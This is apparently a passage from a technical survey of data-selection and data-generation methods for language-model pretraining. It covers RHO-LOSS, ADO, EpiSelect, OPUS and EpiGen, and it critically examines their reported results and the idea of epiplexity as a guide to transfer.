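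None of these experiments tests the route suggested by the murder mystery, in which a model exceeds people by inferring something the writers already knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this possibility in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where he asks whether predicting internet text can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves, which is easy to write but hard to predict.

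The example shows that the task can demand more than human ability, but not that training will teach a model to do it. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, GPT-2 learned almost nothing about how to factor. Testing the strongest current models would not show whether prediction alone teaches such skills, because their developers also reward them for correct solutions. A better test would be to train a model only to predict text, give it new mysteries that most readers get wrong, and check how much probability it assigns to the culprit's name just before the name appears.

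## Choosing among data sources during training

A model may learn a lot from a source early in training but little from it by the halfway point. Repetitive code might stop being useful after a few billion tokens, while the model is still getting better at encyclopedia articles when the run ends. Static filters and mixtures tuned on proxy models can't respond to this because they fix the choice of data before training starts. Other methods track the losses during the run and adjust the data in response.

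### Reducible loss

Training on whatever the model currently predicts worst fills the batches with noise. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, proposed a correction called reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. It uses a second, usually smaller model, trained on separate data of the same kind:

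score(x) = current model's loss on x − reference model's loss on x

The reference model's loss roughly estimates how much of x would remain unpredictable after training. The scores below use made-up losses for the three inputs from earlier.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated line, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random hashes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
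| Source code | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At every step, the trainer draws a large batch of candidates and trains only on those with the highest scores.

Mindermann and colleagues want to train on the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data. Finding it directly would take a trial training step for every candidate. By Bayes' theorem, an ideal Bayesian learner's improvement on the held-out data from learning a candidate x equals its improvement on x from learning the held-out data. The second quantity is much easier to measure, because one reference model serves for every candidate. Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so the score is only an approximation.

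On Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million clothing images from the web, many of them mislabeled, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and ended 2% more accurate. The reference model did not have to be good, since a single small one with 62% accuracy worked for five different architectures.

Taking 18 times fewer steps reduces computing by less than 18 times, because the candidates also have to be scored. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so with ten candidates for each example selected, scoring takes over three times as much computing as training. Mindermann and colleagues suggest doing the scoring on extra machines. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested the method on language models and counted the scoring towards the training budget, but not the computing used for the reference model. Summarizing the outcome in *Adaptive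 Data Optimization* (2024), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues write that selection methods often fail to beat ordinary training when both use the same amount of computing.

RHO-LOSS also gives low scores to outliers, because the reference model was trained on few similar examples and also predicts them badly. This is reasonable for a clothing classifier, whose inputs will mostly be ordinary clothes, but it is a drawback for a model whose future uses are unknown. An unusual source full of learnable structure could score as low as noise if the reference model was trained on very little of it.

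Many later methods build on this idea. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) lists several, including Rho-1, which scores individual tokens, and JEST, which selects whole batches jointly. *BLADE* (2026) points out that a fixed reference model becomes less useful as the main model improves, and therefore updates the reference model from the main one at intervals.

### Adaptive Data Optimization

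ADO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, uses no reference model. It works with whole domains, such as code or web pages, and extrapolates each one's training curve to estimate how much of the domain's loss is reducible.

ADO's developers had some reason to think the order of training data matters. In a small experiment, they searched for the best order in which to present a fixed dataset to a simple model. Over 50 runs, the orders they found clearly beat random ones, even when the model started from new random weights. But the search took far more computation than the training, so it was impractical. ADO is meant to get some of the benefit with much less computation.

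For each domain, ADO fits the curve

L(n) = ε + βn^(−α)

where n is the number of training samples so far and ε is the loss the curve would eventually level off at. The rate at which the loss is falling is then

−dL/dn = (1/n) · α · (L − ε)

Here α measures how quickly the model learns the domain, and L − ε is the reducible loss. An older method called ODM favours domains with a high loss L and ignores ε, so it tends to neglect code, whose loss is low from early on. In models with 124 million parameters, the final loss on GitHub code was 1.54 with ODM and 1.40 with ADO.

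Training on one domain can lower the loss on another, as physics papers might for mathematics. ADO therefore multiplies the rate by a credit score, which is the square root of the domain's recent share of the training data. It then multiplies by the domain's share of the whole dataset to get a preference for that domain. If two domains have the same size, credit and α, and their reducible losses are 1.0 and 0.2, the preferences are 83% and 17%.

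The actual mixture changes more slowly because it gives a weight of 10% to the latest preferences and 90% to their average over the run so far. No domain falls below about 1%. The whole procedure added 20 minutes to a training run of three and a half days.

Jiang and colleagues tested ADO on the Pile, with 15 billion training tokens for the smaller models and 125 billion for the larger ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, mostly of common sense and simple science.

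| Mixture | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADO | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Natural (in proportion to tokens) | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| DoReMi (tuned with proxy models) | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| Equal shares | 45.7% | 55.7% |

The natural mixture came second at both model sizes, although it involves no selection. Jiang and colleagues say very few earlier studies included it as a baseline. At 1.3 billion parameters, ADO beat the natural mixture on four of the seven tests and lost on the other three.

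ADO had a slightly higher loss than the natural mixture on held-out text from the Pile, but a lower one on SlimPajama and FineWeb, which are more heavily filtered. Jiang and colleagues speculate that favouring learnable data may amount to favouring high-quality data. They also mention as a weakness that ADO won't necessarily favour code, because code is easy to predict, even if it helps models to reason.

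In 2026, Finzi and colleagues computed the prequential estimate for these runs. The ADO run had higher epiplexity than the natural one, although ADO wasn't designed to increase it. This isn't very surprising, since ADO favours domains where the model is learning quickly, and the estimate adds up how much the model learned. They also explain why such a run needn't have a lower training loss. Domains with a lot left to learn tend to have higher losses, so training on more of them can raise the loss curve and enlarge the area beneath it.

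The result fits the hypothesis that data rich in structure transfer better, but it comes from comparing only two ways of sampling from one dataset. ADO changed the proportions of many domains at once, and any of those changes could have improved the test scores.

### How EpiSelect works

EpiSelect, which Su and colleagues introduced in August 2026, aims directly for high epiplexity. The prequential estimate requires the final loss, which is unknown during training, so EpiSelect uses the current loss instead and estimates how much the area would grow if the model trained on a little more data from each domain.

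With a single domain, this has a simple answer. Suppose the model has trained on n tokens and further training lowers its loss by a small amount δ. The floor under the curve drops by δ, so each of the n earlier tokens contributes δ more to the area. The gain from one more token is therefore n times the rate at which the loss is falling:

n · (1/n) · α · (L − ε) = α(L − ε)

The n cancels, leaving the same two factors as in ADO.

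With several domains, tokens from one may also help with another. EpiSelect replaces the separate curves with a cross-domain scaling law. The predicted loss on domain m is

L_m = ε_m + β_m (Σₖ γ_mk nₖ)^(−α_m)

where nₖ is the number of tokens seen from domain k, and γ_mk says how much each of them counts towards learning domain m. For each m, the γ values add up to 1. The predicted gain from another token of domain k adds up its effects on every domain:

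gₖ = Σ over m of α_m (L_m − ε_m) · γ_mk n_m / (Σᵢ γ_mi nᵢ)

For example, suppose a model has read a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, and both have α = 0.3 and a reducible loss of 1.0. Suppose also that training on code accounts for 20% of what the model learns about mathematics, but training on mathematics doesn't help it learn code. The gain is then 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 for code and 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 for mathematics, so code gets more weight even though the model is learning both equally fast.

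The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Train for 1,000 steps on the natural mixture, recording the loss and the token count for each domain.
2. Fit the cross-domain law to everything recorded so far.
3. Calculate the gain gₖ for each domain.
4. Turn the gains into sampling weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to exp(gₖ/τ). Su and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1.
5. Average these weights with earlier ones, and raise any that fall below a minimum.
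6. Train for another 1,000 steps with the new weights and go back to step 2.

Each fit takes about 12 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for ADO. The fitting adds less than 5% to the training time of a model with 124 million parameters and less than 1% for one with 1.3 billion.

### How strongly EpiSelect selects

The softmax strongly affects how selective the method is. Suppose two domains don't affect each other, α = 0.3, and their reducible losses are 1.0 and 0.2. Their gains are then 0.30 and 0.06. Since exp(0.30) is about 1.35 and exp(0.06) is about 1.06, their weights are 56% and 44%. ADO's preferences for the same pair were 83% and 17%. With τ = 0.1, the softmax would give 92% and 8%.

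At a temperature of 1, even a useless domain gets a large share of the tokens. Random hashes have a gain of zero, but they would still get 43% of the tokens if the only other domain had a gain of 0.30. If one domain had a gain of 0.30 and 29 others had gains of 0.06, the first would get 4.2%, barely more than an equal share of 3.3%. Unless the real gains vary much more than this, EpiSelect's mixture should be fairly close to equal weights. Gains can be larger when a domain helps many others, so the spread of the weights depends on the fitted γ values.

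The γ values are hard to estimate from a single run. If every domain kept a constant share of the mixture, all the token counts would rise in step, and a change in β could exactly cancel a change in γ. We can tell which domain is helping which only if the mixture changes. Su and colleagues report that the fitted law typically predicts the recorded losses to within about 2%, but a close fit doesn't show that the γ values are right.

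They found that training on a domain mostly helps performance on that same domain, with a few strong effects between domains that often run in only one direction. This is plausible, but the fitting procedure starts from values that already give each domain the most influence over its own loss, so the pattern may partly reflect the starting point. Aioli, an earlier method that also models interactions between domains, estimates how each domain affects the validation loss on another, according to *DataFlex* (2026). This is closer to a direct measurement.

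### Results on the Common Pile

Su and colleagues tested EpiSelect on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text from 30 sources. They took at most 2 billion tokens from each of the six largest sources and everything from the rest, for a total of about 30 billion. Each model trained on roughly 15 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests, with the standard deviation across three random seeds.

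| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 38.7 ± 0.5% | 42.2 ± 0.2% |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2% | 42.8 ± 0.2% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3% | 43.3 ± 0.1% |

For the small models, ADO and EpiSelect are tied, since the difference of 0.1 points is about half its standard error. At 1.3 billion parameters, EpiSelect's lead over ADO is between three and four times its standard error. The choice of seeds is unlikely to explain a lead that large, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. EpiSelect's lead of 1.1 points over no selection is much larger than the noise.

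With the large models, about 40% of EpiSelect's lead over ADO comes from one test, BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. EpiSelect scored 33.4% on it and ADO 31.5%. Oddly, all three methods did worse on BBQ with the large models (no more than 34%) than with the small ones (at least 40%). Without BBQ, EpiSelect's lead over ADO at the larger size shrinks to about 0.3 points, though EpiSelect still matched or beat ADO on eight of the other nine tests.

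Repeating the runs with different seeds also can't show why EpiSelect did better. The comparison lacks an important control, a mixture that weights all 30 sources equally. If the softmax keeps EpiSelect close to equal weights, the improvement over no selection might come from greater variety, with the epiplexity forecasts adding little. Equal weights did badly in the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison by Jiang and colleagues, but that run was eight times as long, so small domains would have been repeated much more.

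Repetition may also be a problem in this experiment. The smallest sources contain a few million tokens, whereas an equal share of the run would be about 520 million. If the sources were weighted equally, the model would read a five-million-token source about 100 times, enough for memorization to inflate the prequential estimate.

In the small models, EpiSelect led to higher measured epiplexity, which it was designed to raise, than either ADO or no selection. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this will always happen. EpiSelect picks whatever is expected to give the largest immediate gain, and a series of such choices may not lead to the highest total by the end of the run.

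### Why one domain beat ADO on the Pile

Su and colleagues had first tried the part of the Pile without copyright problems. It has 17 domains and about 210 billion tokens, 41% of them from PileCC, a collection of ordinary web pages. Different selection methods gave very similar results, and the amount of PileCC each one used was enough to predict its score. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model on PileCC alone, and it beat ADO.

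PileCC's size is a large part of the reason. It contains about 86 billion tokens, enough for several 15-billion-token runs without repeating a page. The tests also suit it, because they involve finding the most likely continuation of an everyday story or answering a simple science question, and web pages cover both well. None of the tests involves writing a program, so PileCC may be the best source for them without being the best one for a general-purpose model.

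A selector can therefore do well on the Pile just by choosing more web pages, which could explain ADO's earlier success more simply. Jiang and colleagues reported that PileCC received the largest weight at both model sizes. ADO also did better than the natural mixture on SlimPajama and FineWeb, which consist largely or entirely of web text, and slightly worse on the Pile's own mixture of sources. Choosing more web pages would produce this pattern whether or not ADO's forecasts of learning were accurate.

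The same doubt applies to the finding that ADO raised epiplexity. PileCC has the highest epiplexity of the Pile's five largest domains, so using more of it could raise both epiplexity and test scores. A trainer who followed epiplexity would also have chosen PileCC, so this doesn't count against using epiplexity as a guide. But we can't tell from the ADO runs whether structure mattered or some other property of web pages did, such as their resemblance to the tests.

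The PileCC run used a small model, so it doesn't directly refute the ADO result at larger scale. A PileCC-only run of 125 billion tokens would have to repeat some of its data, and a mixture might perform better.

Su and colleagues built a version of the Common Pile that caps each of the six largest sources at 2 billion tokens, so a selection method can't do well by drawing all its training data from one of them unless repetition is harmless. The cap makes the dataset a better test of selection methods, but it also rules out training on a single large source, which a trainer with plenty of web text might reasonably prefer.

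### OPUS: scoring each sequence against a target

ADO and EpiSelect treat every document in a domain alike. OPUS, the benchmark-guided method that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, scores individual sequences of text at every training step.

Its target, or proxy, is the benchmark-like text mentioned earlier: the 30 million tokens of the training corpus that an existing text-matching model rates as closest to benchmark questions. Each candidate sequence z then gets the score

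η(u · g) − η²(u · G)

where η is the learning rate, u is the direction in which training on z would move the model's parameters, g is the gradient of the loss on the proxy, and G is the sum of the directions for sequences already chosen for this batch. A sequence scores well if training on it should reduce the loss on the proxy, and it loses points for duplicating what the batch already contains.

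This is close to the single-step formula from the proxy-model experiments. The main improvement is that u accounts for how modern optimizers, the algorithms that update the parameters, adjust the gradient. Computing the full score for every candidate would be very slow, so OPUS scores only 512 tokens of each sequence and compresses directions with up to 10 million components into 8,192 numbers. With these shortcuts, selection adds about 4.7% to the computation. OPUS samples the batch from a softmax over the scores, so that noisy scores don't fully determine which candidates it picks.

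OPUS and EpiSelect would both give low scores to random hashes and to a line the model already knows. They could score source code differently, because EpiSelect favours code for as long as the model is learning from it, while OPUS favours it only if learning it also helps with the proxy.

In one of the main comparisons, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens of web text. Its average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 41.75% with OPUS and 40.29% with random selection. Most of that difference comes from WSC, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

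| GPT-2 XL on web text | WSC | Average of the other nine | Average of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 36.54% | 40.71% | 40.29% |
| OPUS, ordinary proxy | 37.50% | 41.42% | 41.03% |
| OPUS, benchmark-like proxy | 48.08% | 41.05% | 41.75% |

WSC questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. OPUS's 11.5-point gain on WSC moved its score closer to that level. On the other nine benchmarks, its lead over random selection is 0.34 points. Without WSC, the benchmark-like proxy also does worse than the ordinary one, which weakens the argument for building it.

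Better evidence comes from tests that played no part in choosing the proxy. On six of these, the same model averaged 40.07% with OPUS and 38.09% with random selection. OPUS was ahead on all six, though about half of the gain came from a single test. Perplexity on held-out text from ten subject areas was also lower with OPUS (3.26 versus 3.37). But choosing the text with the highest loss gave 3.28, so most of that improvement didn't require a target.

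A target makes more sense when the trainer knows what the model is for. Wang and colleagues also continued training Qwen3-8B on scientific text and tested it on science questions. Training on half a billion tokens selected with OPUS gave better results than training on 3 billion tokens without selection.

### Changing the weight of the loss

Most methods that adjust a mixture change both how much of each domain the model sees and how much errors on that domain count in each update. Doubling the share of mathematics, for example, doubles both. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) separates the two with a method called LARE, which leaves the mixture unchanged and multiplies each domain's loss by a factor that it adjusts during training according to recent losses.

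A useful control for EpiSelect would keep the natural mixture and use EpiSelect's weights to scale the losses. If the gains remained, they would come from giving more weight to domains where the model is still learning, not from showing it more of their text. Scaling the losses would also avoid repeating small sources more often.

Learned weights for data sources tend to fluctuate during training. To make them more reliable, *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) replaces a single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible sets, so that uncertain estimates have less influence.

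*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) tests data mixtures during the training run. Its method, OP-MIX, trains a small add-on to the current model for each domain. Blending the add-ons in different proportions imitates the effect of different mixtures, so the trainer can compare many mixtures without training on each. The add-ons start from what the main model has already learned, unlike a separate proxy model. But the trainer still has to choose text or tasks on which to compare the blends, whereas EpiSelect needs only the training losses.

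## Training a generator to write learnable data

EpiSelect can only choose among existing sources. A trainer who needs more data can train a second model, the generator, to write it, and reward the generator when the learner benefits. The hard part is finding a reward that the generator can't earn by writing noise or repeating itself.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Researchers in artificial curiosity faced the same problem around 1990, when they wanted agents to explore without a set task. Their first systems rewarded the agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that this fails because an agent facing a screen of white noise keeps making large errors and so has no reason to look away. The remedy, from 1991, was to reward improvements in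 the predictions instead. The agent then gets no reward from white noise, where its predictions never improve, and soon stops getting any from a dark room, where they quickly become perfect.

The 2008 version measures the improvement in bits. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to compress the record further. Its reward is proportional to the number of bits each improvement saves. For example, if learning the law of gravity shrinks a record of falling objects from a million bits to 600,000, the agent earns 400,000. Observing more falling objects will then earn it very little. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that this is close to the minimum description length principle.

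Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied a similar idea to robots in 2007. Their robot tends to choose activities where its predictions are improving fastest. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) instead rewards a teacher model, which learns to choose sub-tasks that speed up a student's learning.

### How EpiGen works

EpiGen, which Su and colleagues introduced together with EpiSelect, rewards a generator for increasing the prequential estimate of epiplexity. EpiGen uses the learner's current loss as the floor under the loss curve, as EpiSelect does. Training on batch t lowers or raises that floor for every batch so far, so the increase in the estimate is

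r = Σ over i ≤ t of [ loss on batch i before this update − loss on batch i after it ]

This is Schmidhuber's compression progress, with the generated text as the stored record. EpiGen keeps that text in a buffer, which it uses only to measure the reward. The generator and the learner both start as copies of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and then repeat this loop:

1. The generator writes a batch of 32 passages, each 512 tokens long.
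2. EpiGen draws 16 earlier batches from the buffer, adds the new one, and measures the learner's average loss on them.
3. The learner trains on the new batch for ten steps.
4. EpiGen measures the loss on the same batches again. The fall is the reward.
5. The generator takes one training step, and the new batch joins the buffer.

Over 6,000 rounds, the generator writes about 98 million tokens.

The generator's training step uses a method called REINFORCE. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. That doesn't work here, because the generator picks tokens at random, so changing its parameters changes the odds of writing a passage but not the passage it has already written. REINFORCE adjusts the odds directly, by moving the parameters in proportion to

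(r − b) · ∇ log P(x)

where x is the batch, P(x) is the generator's probability of writing it, and ∇ log P(x) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The baseline b is a running average of past rewards. Suppose a generator writes recipes half the time and random hashes the other half, and earns 3 for recipes and 1 for hashes, so b is about 2. After a recipe, r − b is +1, and the step makes recipes more likely. After hashes, r − b is −1, and the step makes hashes less likely.

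All 32 passages in a batch share one reward, so a useless passage gets a high reward whenever the rest of the batch is good. This should average out, but it may take many batches. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) addresses the same problem in generators that write data to improve a chosen measure of another model. Its method rewards each example for its own influence on that measure, which closely approximates rewarding whole datasets but takes far less compute.

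### Why the buffer matters

Su and colleagues also trained generators with two simpler rewards, one that favoured text with low perplexity and one based only on the current batch. As a control, they trained a learner on text from a frozen generator. The table includes the average score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The repetition column gives the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same passage.

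| Source of text | GPT-2 perplexity of the text | Repetition | Learner's perplexity on OpenWebText | Learner's GLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3.4% | – | – |
| None (original GPT-2) | – | – | 24.7 | 73.9 |
| Frozen generator | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| EpiGen | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 76.7 |
| Low-perplexity reward | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 | 75.9 |
| Current-batch reward | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 | 76.3 |

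The low-perplexity reward failed because repetition is the easiest way to write predictable text. The current-batch reward also failed, but its generator drifted towards noise instead.

Su and colleagues describe the current-batch reward once as based on learning and once as based directly on the learner's loss. If the reward was the loss itself, it has the white-noise problem again. But even if the reward was the fall in loss, noise could still score higher than prose, because the learner trains on each batch ten times and may start to memorize it. Suppose memorization lowers the loss on a noisy batch from 10.0 to 9.8, while ten steps on ordinary prose lower its loss from 4.00 to 3.95. The reward on the current batch alone would then be 0.20 for noise and 0.05 for prose.

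The buffer can reverse this. Memorizing noise doesn't help the learner predict the 16 earlier batches, so the average fall in loss over all 17 is 0.20/17, or about 0.012. If the prose also lowers the loss on each earlier batch by 0.02, its average fall is larger, at 0.37/17, or about 0.022.

EpiGen avoided both failures, but it's less clear that training the generator on its reward was better than leaving it frozen. Its text was slightly more predictable than the frozen generator's and less repetitive, though real text is more repetitive than either. Its learner also became worse at predicting real text than the frozen generator's learner did. The reward rose during training, so the generator changed. Su and colleagues take the similarity between samples from early and late in training as a sign that the generator did not collapse, but a generator that had changed very little would also produce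 similar samples.

### What the learner gained and lost

Training on generated text made every learner worse at predicting real text. The same happened on two other web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. On FineWeb, perplexity rose from 35.1 to 37.7 with the frozen generator and to 39.4 with EpiGen. Su and colleagues find this unsurprising because randomly sampled text is often ungrammatical.

The GLUE scores improved, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the reward. The learner trained on EpiGen's text gained 2.8 points over the original GPT-2, and the learner trained on the frozen generator's text gained 2.1. Even the learner trained on highly repetitive text gained 2.0. If the gains came from structure in the generated text, that learner should have gained much less.

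About 2.2 of EpiGen's 2.8 points come from one of the seven tests, CoLA, which measures how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The original GPT-2's CoLA score had a standard deviation of 9.5 across three runs, compared with 2.2 to 3.2 for the learners with extra training. Perhaps extra training on almost any text makes the fine-tuning before the test more reliable. Su and colleagues treat the GLUE results as preliminary evidence that text from a pretrained generator can help, and say that differences between generators are small compared with variation between seeds.

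They also froze the finished EpiGen generator and trained new copies of GPT-2 on mixtures of its text and OpenWebText in different proportions. Copies trained on 25% or 50% generated text had higher GLUE averages than copies trained on only one kind. This is useful to a trainer with limited real text. But OpenWebText is a reproduction of GPT-2's original training data, so the model may already have learned much of what it contains. Real text that was new to the model might have done better on its own. The same problem affects their finding that learners trained on generated text did about as well as learners trained on the same number of OpenWebText tokens.

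In a further experiment, Su and colleagues put real text in the buffer while still training the learner only on generated text. They did this because, in their view, the buffer should represent everything the learner has ever trained on, most of which was web text. As the share of real text in the buffer rose from 0 to 100%, the learner's perplexity on web text fell back towards the original GPT-2's, and its average accuracy on ten other tests rose above the original's. But when the buffer holds only real text, the reward measures whether the generated text helps the learner predict web pages, rather than how much structure the generated text contains. This makes EpiGen more like OPUS, the method that selects text to help with a target.

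### Starting from random weights

When both networks started from random weights, EpiGen lowered the GLUE average by 0.3 points. Its gains therefore depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from real text. An untrained network produces nearly random tokens, so probably no batch is much more useful than another and the rewards give REINFORCE almost no signal.

Cowsik and colleagues got a generator to work starting from random weights by having it write short programs instead of text. A simple virtual machine runs each program, and the learner predicts the bytes the program prints. Even a random program sometimes contains a loop that prints a pattern, which gives the generator something to build on. By round 512, it had written programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, which none of 164 million random programs did.

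Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random bytes. Their final reward depends on how the learner's parameters have moved over the latter half of its training so far. A program gets a higher reward if its output would push the parameters strongly along that same line. Like EpiGen's buffer, this ties the reward to what the learner has learned over a long period.

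The table compares several rewards by the loss of million-parameter learners on web text, which none of the learners trained on. Guessing every byte with equal probability would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Reward for the generator | Loss on web text (bits per byte) |
| --- | --- |
| Match with the learner's past movement | 5.34 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 |
| Fall in loss on the new sequence only | 7.40 |
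| None (random programs) | 7.75 |

Rewarding only the fall in loss on the new sequence was barely better than using random programs. This supports looking beyond the current batch, although the runs with that reward varied a lot and one stopped early.

This approach still relies on some real data, because Cowsik and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate using the loss on web text and DNA. Their largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Data from hand-designed random grammars worked better than the trained generator's data for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

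The generator's output became more useful with training. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from successively later stages of the generator's training. The later programs had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them were better at predicting unseen text, audio and images. Models that began ordinary training from a self-play model also needed less real data. On a collection of sound recordings, they converged after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, not counting the computing used for self-play. The difference in final loss was much smaller.

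### Self-play with checked answers

In most self-play for language models, one copy of a model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. The system must then check the answers. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero does this by running code, while Agent0 uses a majority vote. These systems usually favour problems of moderate difficulty. Difficulty matters because, with most existing reinforcement learning methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right, as Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO*.

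EpiGen needs no answer checker, which Su and colleagues present as an advantage. This lets it work with kinds of text that no program could check, but its reward does not depend on whether the text is true. A learner can become good at predicting false statements, and EpiGen would reward that too. One passage generated at the end of training quotes the British politician George Osborne and then attributes the remark to the president of Russia.

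Checking answers doesn't guarantee worthwhile questions either. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that simply return their input.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected competition mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote practice questions with answers, and a second copy, the student, trained on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems, which the teacher never saw.

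Students that trained on the best practice questions and then on hard problems solved about 19% of new hard problems within 32 attempts, compared with 9.6% for students that trained only on hard problems. Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers with a reward for writing moderately difficult questions. Their questions were much less varied. They covered the equivalent of about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers whose reward came from the real problems. Students of one of these three teachers made little or no progress.

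Only 33% of the best practice questions had fully correct answers, compared with 55% of the questions from the moderate-difficulty teachers, so correctness mattered less than one might expect. The method's main drawback is the compute it needs, because each reward requires training several students. It also needs a set of real problems, so a trainer who doesn't yet know what the model is for can't use it.

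### Measuring epiplexity during self-play

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Wei Liu and colleagues used epiplexity to investigate why models often stop improving after a few rounds of self-play. They ran Absolute Zero's method for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model and measured the epiplexity of the problems from each round. In each problem, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. This table covers the program-writing problems.

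| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver's reward | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Epiplexity (thousands of bits) | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |

The solver's reward rose overall for all three kinds of problem, while epiplexity fluctuated. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward can rise even when the data is unstable or degenerate.

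The swings look suspicious, however, because epiplexity jumps between about 77,000 bits and about 460,000 bits with nothing in between. The estimate comes from whichever training epoch scores best. If two epochs score almost the same, a tiny change in the data could switch which one is chosen, producing such jumps even if the problems had hardly changed. Reporting the chosen epoch for each round would show whether this is the cause.

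Liu and colleagues also measured the epiplexity of the same problems with solvers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It first rose with the solver's size and then fell. They think the largest solvers memorized the problems instead of learning their structure. Alternatively, the larger pretrained models may have already learned more about programming and had less left to learn.

They argue that lasting improvement needs three things:

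- The solver's progress has to reach the proposer and the verifier, the part that checks answers. Otherwise the problems become too easy and the checks too weak.
- The model's capacity has to grow, through more parameters or more computing per problem, so that it can absorb harder material.
- The system has to seek outside information, such as documents that suggest new kinds of problem. A closed loop can only rework what its starting weights contain.

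They don't test any of these proposals in their experiments. They caution that learnable information may not be useful for a given task, and recommend tracking accuracy as well as epiplexity.

The EpiGen results give some support to the third proposal, since real text helped both in the training mixture and in the buffer. The results from Cowsik and colleagues suggest a limit to it, because their models kept improving with no outside data in training. Those models learned general patterns, such as copying and recursion. Cowsik and colleagues accept that self-play cannot supply facts about a particular world, which have to come from contact with that world.

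## Whether data with more structure leads to better transfer

EpiSelect and EpiGen are worth using only if a model that has absorbed more structure also does better on tasks outside its training data. Finzi and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which comes down to three claims:

1. Some datasets make a learner build more internal machinery than others.
2. A learner can reuse parts of that machinery on other tasks.
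3. Other things being equal, more machinery means more reusable parts, and so better transfer.

The loss-curve measurements support the first claim, at least for transformers. The weak point is the step from "some parts are reusable" to "more parts means more reuse". If one dataset leads a model to build 100 routines, of which one helps with a new task, and another leads it to build 20, of which five help, the second dataset is better for that task, although it taught the model a fifth as much. The argument works if the reusable share is roughly the same across datasets, but the definition of epiplexity doesn't ensure this.

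Standard learning theory doesn't supply the missing step. Qiu and colleagues use their compressed networks in a well-known type of guarantee, called a PAC-Bayes bound:

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here L is the length of the model's description in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, Δ is the range of possible losses, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a billion examples and losses between 0 and 1, the bound limits the gap to about 0.019 for a model of a million bits and about 0.037 for a model of four million bits. At the same training loss, the guarantee therefore gets worse as the model absorbs more. The bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

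Su and colleagues say only that they hope what a model learns from data with more structure will be useful elsewhere, so this still has to be tested experimentally.

### Parts that models reuse

The usual example of a reusable part is the induction head, which Finzi and colleagues cite from a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, the head predicts "Okafor" the next time it reads "Mrs". The same head works on variable names in code and on strings of random symbols because it depends on repetition, not meaning.

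*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), by Michael Hu and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that parts of a model survive a change of task. They trained language models on artificial languages, such as nested brackets, before training them on natural text. A model with a billion parameters then needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one trained only on natural text. Attention heads formed during the artificial training remained important for the model's performance on grammar tests.

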